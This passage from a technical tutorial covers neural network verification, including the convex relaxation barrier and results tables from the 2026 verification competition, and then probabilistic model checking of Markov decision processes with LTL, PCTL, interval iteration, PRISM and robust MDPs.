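### The limit on treating neurons separately

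A better convex enclosure for each ReLU could not have avoided the splits, because the triangle is already the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between −2 and 2. At the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, both totals are 1, and the triangles allow both neurons to output 1.5, which gives y = 3. Every method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex set therefore allows y = 3 as well. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

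An inequality that links the neurons can overcome the barrier. In the example, h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds for every permitted input, and it gives y ≤ 2 without any split. α,β-CROWN adds such inequalities, known as cutting planes, during its search. Useful ones are hard to find because a network with thousands of unstable neurons has an enormous number of groups of neurons to consider.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

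Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the outputs over a neighbourhood of each example and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong label. This produces weights for which simple bounds are tight, often by making more neurons stable.

Training a network in this way lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition gives figures for image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained with this method. One network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, was trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in every colour value. It classifies 83.54 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.04 per cent. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classifies only 57.19 per cent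 correctly, with robustness proved for 35.49 per cent.

These proof rates depend on the verifier as well as the network. A wider version of the 2/255 network has higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37 per cent, but a lower proof rate, 60.28 per cent. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33 per cent of images for the wider network, compared with 6.58 per cent for the narrower one. Either network could therefore be more robust, since the wider network's true robustness could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent and the narrower one's from 66.04 to 72.62 per cent.

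The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the weights express it. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing any output. For example, a stable neuron that passes on its total z can be replaced by max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z) + c, which always equals z but contains ReLUs that switch at z = c.

### The 2026 competition

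Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which ended in Lisbon in July. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The rules capped the sum of these time limits at six hours per benchmark (a group of related instances), but two benchmarks exceeded the cap. Teams could choose between cloud computers of equal cost, with or without a GPU.

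A benchmark belonged to the regular track if at least half the participants voted for it, and to the extended track otherwise. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245, for a total of 3,618 instances. The organisers gave the same marks for right and wrong answers as in 2025, then rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counted as much as one with 1,080. The results for the regular track were as follows.

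| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
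| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Verifiers are penalized for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as for false proofs, so a penalty does not necessarily mean that a verifier is unsound. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them. Higher in the ranking, NeuralSAT scored zero on two benchmarks because of its 94 penalties, and without them it would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

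SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, but doesn't use branch and bound. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. This gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes, but somewhat exaggerates its benefit, because the proposers of some benchmarks had already removed the instances that simple bounds could prove.

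Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the second-placed tool, vibecheck, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines established techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving and tuned slopes, with a new GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. It also came second in the extended track. It received no penalties in the regular track, which is encouraging for code written largely by a language model. However, many of the benchmarks came from earlier years, so its developers could test against them in advance.

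The next table gives the two leading tools' results on each regular benchmark. A dash means no usable parameter count is available.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proofs / counterexamples by α,β-CROWN | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13k | 186 | 139 / 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 1k–4k | 12 | 6 / 6 | 100% | 100% |
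| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 60k–262k | 62 | 45 / 17 | 100% | 100% |
| Dist Shift (distorted digits) | 342k–855k | 72 | 64 / 8 | 100% | 100% |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203k | 60 | 59 / 1 | 100% | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone controller) | 275 | 80 | 68 / 12 | 100% | 100% |
| MalBeWare (malware detection) | 102k–1.5M | 150 | 121 / 29 | 100% | 98.7% |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33k–37M | 194 | 194 / 0 | 100% | 94.8% |
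| ReluSplitter (rewritten networks) | 13k–625k | 120 | 96 / 24 | 100% | 100% |
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 4k | 1,080 | 418 / 662 | 100% | 100% |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logical formulas) | 100–35k | 100 | 50 / 50 | 100% | 100% |
| TLL (lattice networks) | 17k–67M | 32 | 20 / 12 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138M | 18 | 18 / 0 | 100% | 88.9% |
| MetaRoom (camera movement indoors) | 466k–7.4M | 100 | 93 / 6 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
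| ML4ACOPF (power grids) | 4k–680k | 69 | 62 / 6 | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| SoundnessBench (hidden counterexamples) | 1.7M | 60 | 14 / 45 | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 500k–68M | 21 | 8 / 12 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| YOLO (object detection) | – | 72 | 66 / 0 | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6M | 200 | 139 / 38 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 575k–1.1M | 180 | 25 / 127 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
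| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5M–3.8M | 200 | 127 / 33 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Traffic signs | 905k–1.7M | 45 | 0 / 36 | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Challenging Certified Training | – | 60 | 27 / 11 | 63.3% | 55.0% |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68k–76k | 200 | 123 / 0 | 61.5% | 55.5% |

On the extended track, α,β-CROWN solved all 245 instances. It proved 91 and found counterexamples for the other 154, including all 50 that tested whether an ACAS Xu network was monotone.

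Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster. Reluplex spent 109.6 hours on φ1 alone and timed out on φ7. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances, including φ7, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Better hardware accounts for part of this improvement.

A high share of solved instances doesn't mean that the networks satisfied the properties being checked. On SafeNLP, which checks whether a small classifier gives the same label to reworded versions of a sentence, 61 per cent of the properties were false. No tool proved any robustness property for the networks in the traffic sign benchmark, which restrict their weights or activations to +1 and −1.

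Ladner and colleagues conclude that combining GPU-based linear bounds with branch and bound remains the best approach. They suggest keeping some benchmarks fixed to track progress from year to year, and reducing tuning for particular benchmarks. The winning team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, so its lead may partly reflect familiarity with the problems.

### Why size is a poor measure of difficulty

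α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, which has 138 million parameters. It proved only 61.5 per cent of the properties of the vision transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters.

Transformers are harder to verify than VGG-16 partly because of their arithmetic. VGG-16 uses only weighted sums, ReLUs and maximums, which are all piecewise linear. A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes the results through an exponential function. A verifier must bound these curved functions above and below with linear ones, and it can't make them exact by fixing neurons as on or off, as it can with ReLUs.

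The properties also differ. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. The transformer properties allow all 3,072 input values to change by 1/255. Their proposers also removed the easy cases, so the 61.5 per cent applies only to instances that simple bounds could not settle. Little can therefore be inferred from the two results about how either architecture would fare on an ordinary sample of images.

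LSNC-ReLU also pairs a small network with a difficult property. Its network has 275 parameters, but only the top two tools proved any of its instances. The property concerns the stability of a simulated drone across a whole region of states, rather than in a small neighbourhood of a single input.

In this field, a large network is still one with millions of parameters, and proofs cover only small neighbourhoods of selected inputs. The 18 proofs about VGG-16 give no guarantee for any other photograph.

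### Errors in the verifiers

ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so the scoring rules gave ACT full marks. But the benchmark's proposers had filtered out nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. Marabou's false claims in 2023 were on a benchmark of the same kind. ACT also incurred ten penalties elsewhere, so its result needs independent confirmation. The result also lowered its rivals' rescaled scores on this benchmark, with α,β-CROWN's falling from 100 to 61.5.

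The competition also gave credit for proofs from SobolBox, which samples the network as a black box, searches for its most extreme outputs and reports a proof if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, because a more extreme output may lie between the samples. SobolBox earned credit for 204 proofs, including 115 on ACAS Xu. NNV also has a sampling-based mode, which Tumlin and colleagues describe as giving only probabilistic guarantees. Competition points therefore show that answers survived comparison with other tools, not that a proof exists.

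Benchmarks with known answers provide a stronger test. To build SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues trained each network on two competing objectives, to misclassify a chosen point (the planted counterexample) by a small margin and to resist ordinary attacks everywhere else. They discarded any planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find. About half the original instances had no planted counterexample, so a developer could not assume that every property was false. In the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, vibecheck found 39 and PyRAT found 7. NeuralSAT incurred eight penalties. *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs instances whose answers follow from mathematical analysis. It reports several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in widely used verifiers.

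Many numerical problems come from rounding in floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. As a result, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A verifier and a deployed network can therefore disagree if they add the same numbers in a different order. A verifier can protect its own calculations by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT claims floating-point soundness on ordinary processors but makes no such claim for its GPU mode.

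The revised rule for counterexamples did not remove these conflicts. In the extended track's cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which covered all 50 instances. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. At least one instance must therefore count as both proved and violated, which the rule allows in borderline cases.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. A proof about this code covers the rounding it performs, provided the compiler and processor follow the arithmetic rules the verifier assumes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 verification problems in plain C code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and uses them to test eight general software verifiers.

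Engineers may also round a network's weights to save memory. Tumlin and colleagues use star sets to enclose the outputs of every network whose weights lie within a given distance of the originals. They let the weights in one layer of a digit classifier vary by up to 0.2 per cent of their range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits. Their method proved that 69 of 100 test images would keep the correct label, while an earlier method proved this for 13. The new method does not yet cover the rounding that occurs when an 8-bit network runs.

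Proof-producing verifiers guard against bugs in the search by producing certificates that a separate program can check. In the example, the certificate would list the three final cases in the branch-and-bound table and give a short derivation for each. When h₁ is off, for example, y equals h₂, which is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1, y is at most 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and repeats the arithmetic with exact fractions. This check does not rely on the GPU code, the tuned slopes or the rule that chose the splits being correct.

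Ladner and colleagues name compulsory certificates as a long-term goal for the competition. The main obstacle is that a certificate grows with the number of cases, and a hard property may need millions of cases. Zhou and colleagues also point out that proof production is tied to the verifier that implements it, so it cannot test other verifiers. Even a certificate checked in exact arithmetic describes an idealised network, so a guarantee about the deployed program needs a further argument about rounding.

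## Checking temporal logic properties of Markov decision processes

The proofs described so far mostly concern what a network outputs for a given input. For a system that acts repeatedly in an uncertain environment, we may also want to know how likely a whole sequence of events is, such as reaching a destination without ever colliding. Probabilistic model checking computes such probabilities for a Markov decision process (MDP), the kind of model the designers of ACAS Xu used to derive their table of advice.

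### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and at least one available action in each state. For every state s and available action a, it gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each state s′. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions. Labels such as "crash" mark the states in which some basic fact holds.

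A robot starts at s and must collect a parcel at c, then deliver it at g. The state x is a crash.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s | a | c with probability 0.9, x with probability 0.1 |
| s | b | g with probability 0.95, x with probability 0.05 |
| c | return | s |
| g | stay | g |
| x | stay | x |

The table fixes the probabilities but leaves open the choice between a and b, which the robot's controller makes in this example. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues write in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* that an open choice can also represent the unknown behaviour of an environment, the order in which parallel processes act, or details the modeller left out.

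A policy resolves the choices between actions by assigning to each finite history a probability distribution over the actions available at its end. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to one action after each history. Under a fixed policy the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which every move has a definite probability. The states of this chain are whole histories, but if the policy has finite memory, pairs of a state and a memory setting are enough. The policy "a until the robot has visited c, then b" needs two memory settings. Under this policy the run s, c, s, g has probability 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.855.

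### Linear temporal logic

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single infinite run. It combines labels with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and two temporal operators:

- X ψ (next) holds if ψ holds at the next step.
- ψ₁ U ψ₂ (until) holds if ψ₂ holds at some step and ψ₁ holds at every step before it.

Two abbreviations cover most practical uses. F ψ, short for "true U ψ", means that ψ eventually holds, and G ψ, short for "¬F ¬ψ", means that ψ always holds. Engineers can nest these operators, so that G F ψ requires ψ to hold infinitely often, F G ψ requires ψ to hold from some point on, and G (request → F reply) requires that every request eventually gets a reply.

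The robot's task is "never x, and eventually c followed later by g", or

φ = G ¬x ∧ F (c ∧ F g).

The run s, c, s, g, g, … satisfies φ, but s, g, g, … does not, because the robot arrives without the parcel.

The probability of φ under a policy is the total probability of the runs that satisfy φ. A model checker computes the maximum or minimum of this probability over all policies. The maximum is relevant when the designer controls the choices, and the minimum when an unpredictable environment makes them. The same algorithm can compute both, because the minimum for φ is 1 minus the maximum for ¬φ. The minimum here is 0, since a robot that always chooses b never visits c.

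### Why the robot needs memory

Always choosing a also fails. The robot collects the parcel, returns to s and sets out for c again, with a 10 per cent chance of crashing on each round. Its chance of surviving 50 rounds is about 0.5 per cent. The robot can go round forever, but such runs have a total probability of 0. Probabilistic model checking therefore distinguishes a property that holds with probability 1 from one that holds on every run.

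A memoryless policy can do better by tossing a coin. Suppose that the robot chooses a with probability p at every visit to s, and let v be its chance of success once it has the parcel. Then

v = 0.9pv + 0.95(1 − p), so v = 0.95(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p).

At the start it must first reach c, so its overall chance of success is

0.9pv = 0.855p(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p).

This probability is largest at p ≈ 0.76, where it is about 0.494. The robot sometimes leaves for g without the parcel and sometimes goes back to c when it already has the parcel. The policy "a, then b" avoids both mistakes and succeeds with probability 0.855.

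An optimal policy for an LTL formula often needs memory, but Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) state in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that every LTL formula has an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses finite memory. If the goal is only to reach a given set of states, a memoryless deterministic policy is enough.

### The branching logic PCTL

Formulas of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) are true or false of states rather than runs. The central formula, P≥p[ψ], is true of a state if, under every policy, the runs from that state satisfy ψ with probability at least p. The formula ψ may have only one temporal operator of its own, but it can contain further P formulas. Forejt and colleagues give the example of requiring that a system that has stopped working will, with probability 1, reach a state where its chance of running without interruption for the next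 100 time units exceeds 0.99. LTL cannot express this because a single run does not include the probabilities of what could have happened from each point.

PCTL does not allow all of φ inside one P operator. An engineer could nest two operators, as in P≥p[F (c ∧ P≥q[F g])], but this bounds the chance of reaching c and the later chance of reaching g separately, whereas φ has a single joint probability.

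Each P operator also ranges over policies independently. To check whether some policy reaches c with probability at least 0.9, the engineer negates the claim that every policy reaches it with probability below 0.9, writing ¬P<0.9[F c]. This formula is true at s because the robot can choose a, and ¬P<0.95[F g] is true at s because the robot can choose b. Their conjunction is therefore true at s, but no single policy meets both bounds. A policy that reaches c with probability 0.9 must start with a, and it then reaches g with probability at most 0.855.

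Controller design requires one policy for the whole formula. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) summarises how hard it is to find one. For PCTL, the problem is NP-complete if the policy must be memoryless and deterministic. If the policy may use memory and randomness, they list the complexity as unknown, and for slightly richer logics the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. They give an algorithm for a fragment of PCTL that allows nested safety requirements, provided that some policy can meet the requirements with a small margin.

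The problem is much easier if the requirements are a plain list of targets, each with a minimum probability. A linear programme can then find a suitable policy in polynomial time, but the policy may need to randomise. Suppose the robot must reach c with probability at least 0.45 and g with probability at least 0.9. If it starts with b, it has no chance of reaching c, and if it starts with a, it reaches g with probability at most 0.855. But if it chooses between a and b with equal probability at the start, and chooses b if it returns from c, it reaches c with probability 0.45 and g with probability 0.9025.

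### From a formula to a reachability problem

The standard algorithm for LTL builds the necessary memory into the MDP, which reduces the problem to computing the probability of reaching certain states.

The first step is to translate the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine that reads the labels along a run and changes state by fixed rules. Four states are enough for φ.

| Automaton state | Meaning | After c | After g | After x | After no label |
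|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | c not yet visited | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ | q₀ |
| q₁ | c visited, g not visited since | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | q₁ |
| q₂ | c visited, then g | q₂ | q₂ | q₃ | q₂ |
| q₃ | x visited | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

Runs are infinite and have no last state, so a Rabin automaton's acceptance condition uses pairs (L, K) of sets of states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. Here one pair suffices, with L = {q₃} and K = {q₂}. The automaton has to be deterministic because the right transition in a non-deterministic one may depend on what happens later in the run, and there is no straightforward way to assign probabilities to such choices.

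The second step is to form the product of the MDP and the automaton. Each product state is a pair, such as (s, q₁), that records where the robot is and what it has achieved. When the robot moves, the automaton reads the label of the new state. The transition probabilities are the same as in the MDP. The robot can reach six of the 16 possible pairs.

| Product state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
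| (s, q₀) | a | (c, q₁) with probability 0.9, (x, q₃) with probability 0.1 |
| (s, q₀) | b | (g, q₀) with probability 0.95, (x, q₃) with probability 0.05 |
| (c, q₁) | return | (s, q₁) |
| (s, q₁) | a | (c, q₁) with probability 0.9, (x, q₃) with probability 0.1 |
| (s, q₁) | b | (g, q₂) with probability 0.95, (x, q₃) with probability 0.05 |
| (g, q₀), (g, q₂), (x, q₃) | stay | the same state |

The third step finds the end components. An end component is a set of states, with a choice of actions for each, in which the system can remain forever and can get from any state to any other. Under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1, because if one of those actions could leave the set, the system would eventually leave. In the product, (s, q₁) and (c, q₁) lie on a loop but do not form an end component, because action a leads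 to a crash with probability 0.1 each time. The only end components are the three states with a "stay" action.

An MDP can have exponentially many end components, so tools look only for the maximal ones, which never outnumber the states. Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009) describe the procedure in *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*. It divides the graph into parts in which every state can reach every other, deletes the actions that might leave their part, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. For a Rabin pair (L, K), the algorithm first removes all product states whose automaton state is in L. It then keeps the maximal end components that contain a state from K. In the robot example, only (g, q₂) passes this test. The state (g, q₀) fails because the robot has arrived without the parcel.

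The last step computes the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. Let V(z) be this probability from product state z. It is 1 inside an accepting end component and 0 where none is reachable. Everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(z) = max over actions a of Σ P(z′ | z, a) V(z′).

The value of a state is thus the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the average over the states it may lead to. For the robot this gives

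- V(s, q₁) = max(0.9 V(c, q₁), 0.95) = 0.95
- V(c, q₁) = V(s, q₁) = 0.95
- V(s, q₀) = max(0.9 V(c, q₁), 0) = 0.855.

The best action is a in (s, q₀) and b in (s, q₁). This policy is memoryless on the product. On the original MDP, it takes a, then b, using the automaton state as its memory.

The algorithm needs all the transition probabilities as input, and its answer is exact for the stated values. Errors in the model therefore carry over into the result. If a led to c with probability 0.88 instead of 0.9, the same policy would succeed with probability 0.836.

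### Value iteration and its stopping test

The equations in the robot example are easy to solve by hand, but there is one for every state, and realistic models have many states. Linear programming solves the equations exactly by minimising the sum of the values, subject to the condition that no state's value is below the value of any of its actions. Forejt and colleagues report that this approach does not scale to models used in practice.

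Most tools use value iteration instead. They set V to 1 in the accepting states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state. After n rounds, V(z) is the maximum probability of reaching an accepting state from z within n steps. The values rise towards the true probabilities, and tools usually stop when no value has changed by more than a threshold ε in the last round.

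A small change in the last round does not mean the remaining error is small, because many small changes can add up. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, value iteration with a threshold of ε = 0.001 stops after 23 rounds at 0.74849. The true value is 0.75, so the error is 0.00151, larger than the threshold.

Haddad and Monmege, in *Reachability in MDPs*, give a far worse case. Their Markov chain has states 0 to 20 and starts at 10, from which it moves to 9 or 11 with equal probability. From any other state between the two ends, it moves one step further out with probability ½ and falls back to 10 with probability ½. The chain is symmetric, so it ends at 0 with probability ½. After ten rounds, value iteration from state 10 has counted only the path that goes straight to 0, which has probability 1/1024. The last change is also 1/1024, just under the threshold of 0.001, so the iteration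 stops. Haddad and Monmege ran this chain in the model checker PRISM, which returned 0.000977 and reported convergence without a warning. A stopping test based on relative changes gave 0.198.

Their remedy, interval iteration, computes a second set of values that starts at 1 wherever the true value is unknown. The same updates bring these values down towards the answer. The true probability always lies between the lower and upper values, so the algorithm can safely stop when the gap is below ε. For the chain above, it returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005 after 10,548 rounds. In the robot example, the bounds for (s, q₀) are 0 and 0.9 after two rounds and meet at 0.855 in the third.

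The upper bounds can get stuck if the system is able to wait. Suppose the robot also has an action "wait" that keeps it at s. The equation for (s, q₁) becomes

V(s, q₁) = max(V(s, q₁), 0.9 V(c, q₁), 0.95),

which V(s, q₁) = 1 satisfies as well as 0.95 does. The upper bound therefore stays at 1 forever, as if waiting could deliver the parcel. The state and its waiting action form an end component, and Haddad and Monmege solve the problem by merging each such component into a single state that keeps only the actions that can leave it. Here this just deletes "wait", and the bounds meet again. For minimum probabilities, they merge all end components outside the target into one failure state, since a policy that wants to avoid the target can stay in them forever.

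They also bound the number of rounds by I⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉, where η is the smallest positive transition probability and I is the number of layers when states are grouped by their distance from a final state. For the chain, with η = ½ and I = 10, the bound is 70,710, nearly seven times the number of rounds needed.

Brázdil and colleagues found the same idea independently at about the same time. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), every model checker until then had relied on a stopping rule without any guarantee. Rounding error remains a separate risk, as it is for neural network verifiers. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses it with proofs, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, of both the algorithm and the merging of end components.

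### Complexity and the growth of the state space

Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that LTL model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The double exponential arises because the number of automaton states can grow that fast. PCTL needs no such automaton, so checking it takes time polynomial in the MDP and linear in the formula. In practice the length of the formula is seldom a problem, because formulas and their automata are usually much smaller than the MDP, as Forejt and colleagues note. The robot's formula, for example, needs four automaton states.

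The size of the MDP is the greater difficulty, because it grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system. A model of one robot on a map with 100 locations has 100 states, or 5,000 if it also tracks 50 battery levels. A model of three such robots has 5,000³ states, or 125 billion, and storing one 8-byte value per state takes a terabyte.

Tools can postpone this explosion in several ways. Decision diagrams store a large table compactly by keeping only one copy of each repeated part. Independent actions by two components often lead to the same state in either order, so a tool using partial order reduction can explore just one order. Abstraction merges similar states, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability from the smaller model, and splits the merged states if the bounds are too far apart.

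Forejt and colleagues timed PRISM in 2011 on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. These are three of their eight results for value iteration.

| Model | States | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address assignment | 1,870,338 | 345 | 16.6 |
| Wireless network | 1,591,710 | 825 | 2.3 |
| Randomised consensus protocol | 166,016 | 90,861 | 637.6 |

The smallest model took by far the longest, because its values converge slowly. Current tools and hardware can do at least this well. The runs used the usual stopping rule, with a threshold of one millionth, so the times do not show how long an answer with guaranteed accuracy would have taken.

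### PRISM and Storm

PRISM is probably the most widely used tool for MDPs, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, all three of whom helped to develop it. Users describe a system in a simple language of states and guarded transitions. The robot looks like this:

```
mdp
module robot
  z : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 = s, 1 = c, 2 = g, 3 = x
  [a]      z=0  -> 0.9:(z'=1) + 0.1:(z'=3);
  [b]      z=0  -> 0.95:(z'=2) + 0.05:(z'=3);
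  [return] z=1  -> (z'=0);
  [stay]   z>=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "c" = z=1;
label "g" = z=2;
label "x" = z=3;
```

The query `Pmax=? [ (G !"x") & (F ("c" & (F "g"))) ]` returns the maximum probability of φ. A larger system consists of several modules, which PRISM combines into one MDP, so it is easy to describe a very large model in a short file.

PRISM can also compute expected values, such as the minimum expected number of steps to a goal, and trade-offs between several objectives. If some probabilities are unknown parameters, it can express the result as a function of them. Storm, a second general-purpose tool, reads PRISM's language as well as a format called JANI. In 2022 it supported a smaller part of the logic than PRISM but added other measures, including long-run averages and conditional probabilities. Researchers have used MDP model checking to plan the movements of mobile robots,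 reconfigure spacecraft and schedule battery charging.

### Partial observability and several agents

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the controller sees only an observation, which several states may share, instead of the current state. Its policy must therefore treat histories that look the same in the same way. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a robot on a grid that cannot tell two locations apart. To reach its goal without entering a hazard, it has to move east from the first and south from the second. A policy that always makes the same move in both has no chance of success. A policy with memory can move east twice, which makes it more likely that the robot is in the second location, and then move south.

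This limitation makes the central problem undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a target with at least a given probability when the number of steps is unlimited. Baier and colleagues cite a similar result for whether some policy gives a positive probability, however small, of visiting a set of states infinitely often. Some restricted problems remain decidable, including those with a fixed number of steps.

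Tools therefore compute bounds instead of exact values. They replace the hidden state with a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. The result is an ordinary MDP, but with infinitely many states, so the tool solves it approximately on a finite grid of beliefs and returns a lower and an upper bound. If these are too far apart to decide the property, the tool refines the grid and repeats the computation. Because the problem is undecidable, no procedure of this kind is guaranteed to decide every case.

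When several agents pursue different goals, the model becomes a stochastic game. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. A typical specification requires that a human operator can bring a robot to its target with probability at least 0.6, whatever the robot does. The maximum in the Bellman equation becomes a minimum in the opponent's states. The problem stays decidable, but for reachability its complexity rises from polynomial time to the class NP ∩ coNP, in which both "yes" and "no" answers have short evidence.

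PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, also handles games with simultaneous moves, although it does not support full LTL for them. These games take more computation. A player may need to randomise to avoid being predictable, as in rock-paper-scissors, so each round of value iteration must solve a linear programme for every state. If the players' goals are different but not directly opposed, the tool looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This requires finding all the equilibria of a small game for every state in every round. For games in which the players also have only partial information, Kwiatkowska and colleagues reported in 2022 that there had been little progress on practical algorithms. They added that none of these models represents agents that learn and adapt as they act.

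## When the probabilities are known only within bounds

The delivery robot's success probability of 0.855 depends on two exact numbers, 0.9 for action a and 0.95 for action b. In practice, an engineer would estimate these from trials, and the estimates would be slightly wrong. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy may be very sensitive to such errors. One remedy is to compute the worst result over every set of probabilities that the evidence allows.

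### Sets of distributions

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, and the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. To use a single distribution, we must choose a number for blue, and by symmetry we might choose 1/3. The two probabilities then look equally well founded, although only the one for red comes from a count.

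Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Peter Walley developed the theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which treats these numbers as betting prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would accept for selling one. If a ball is drawn at random from an urn of 90, of which 60 are blue or green in unknown proportion,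 the prices for blue are 0 and 2/3. Both prices for "blue or green" are 2/3, because every distribution in the set gives the two colours that combined probability. A credal set can therefore hold more information than a list of separate intervals.

### Interval and robust MDPs

A robust MDP has the same states and actions as an ordinary one, but for each state s and action a it gives a set P(s, a) of distributions over the next state. The most common kind is the interval MDP, which puts a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. In the robot example, action a now succeeds with probability between 0.85 and 0.95, action b succeeds with probability between 0.93 and 0.97, and failure still means a crash.

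The analysis treats the problem as a game. The robot chooses an action, and an adversary, usually called nature, chooses the distribution in P(s, a) that is worst for the robot. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the theory of this game independently. Its central result is the robust Bellman equation:

V(z) = max over actions a of min over p in P(z, a) of Σ p(z′) V(z′).

The robot must still collect the parcel, deliver it and never crash. On the product of the MDP and the automaton for this task, the equation gives

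- V(s, q₁) = max(0.85 V(c, q₁), 0.93) = 0.93
- V(c, q₁) = V(s, q₁) = 0.93
- V(s, q₀) = max(0.85 × 0.93, 0) = 0.7905.

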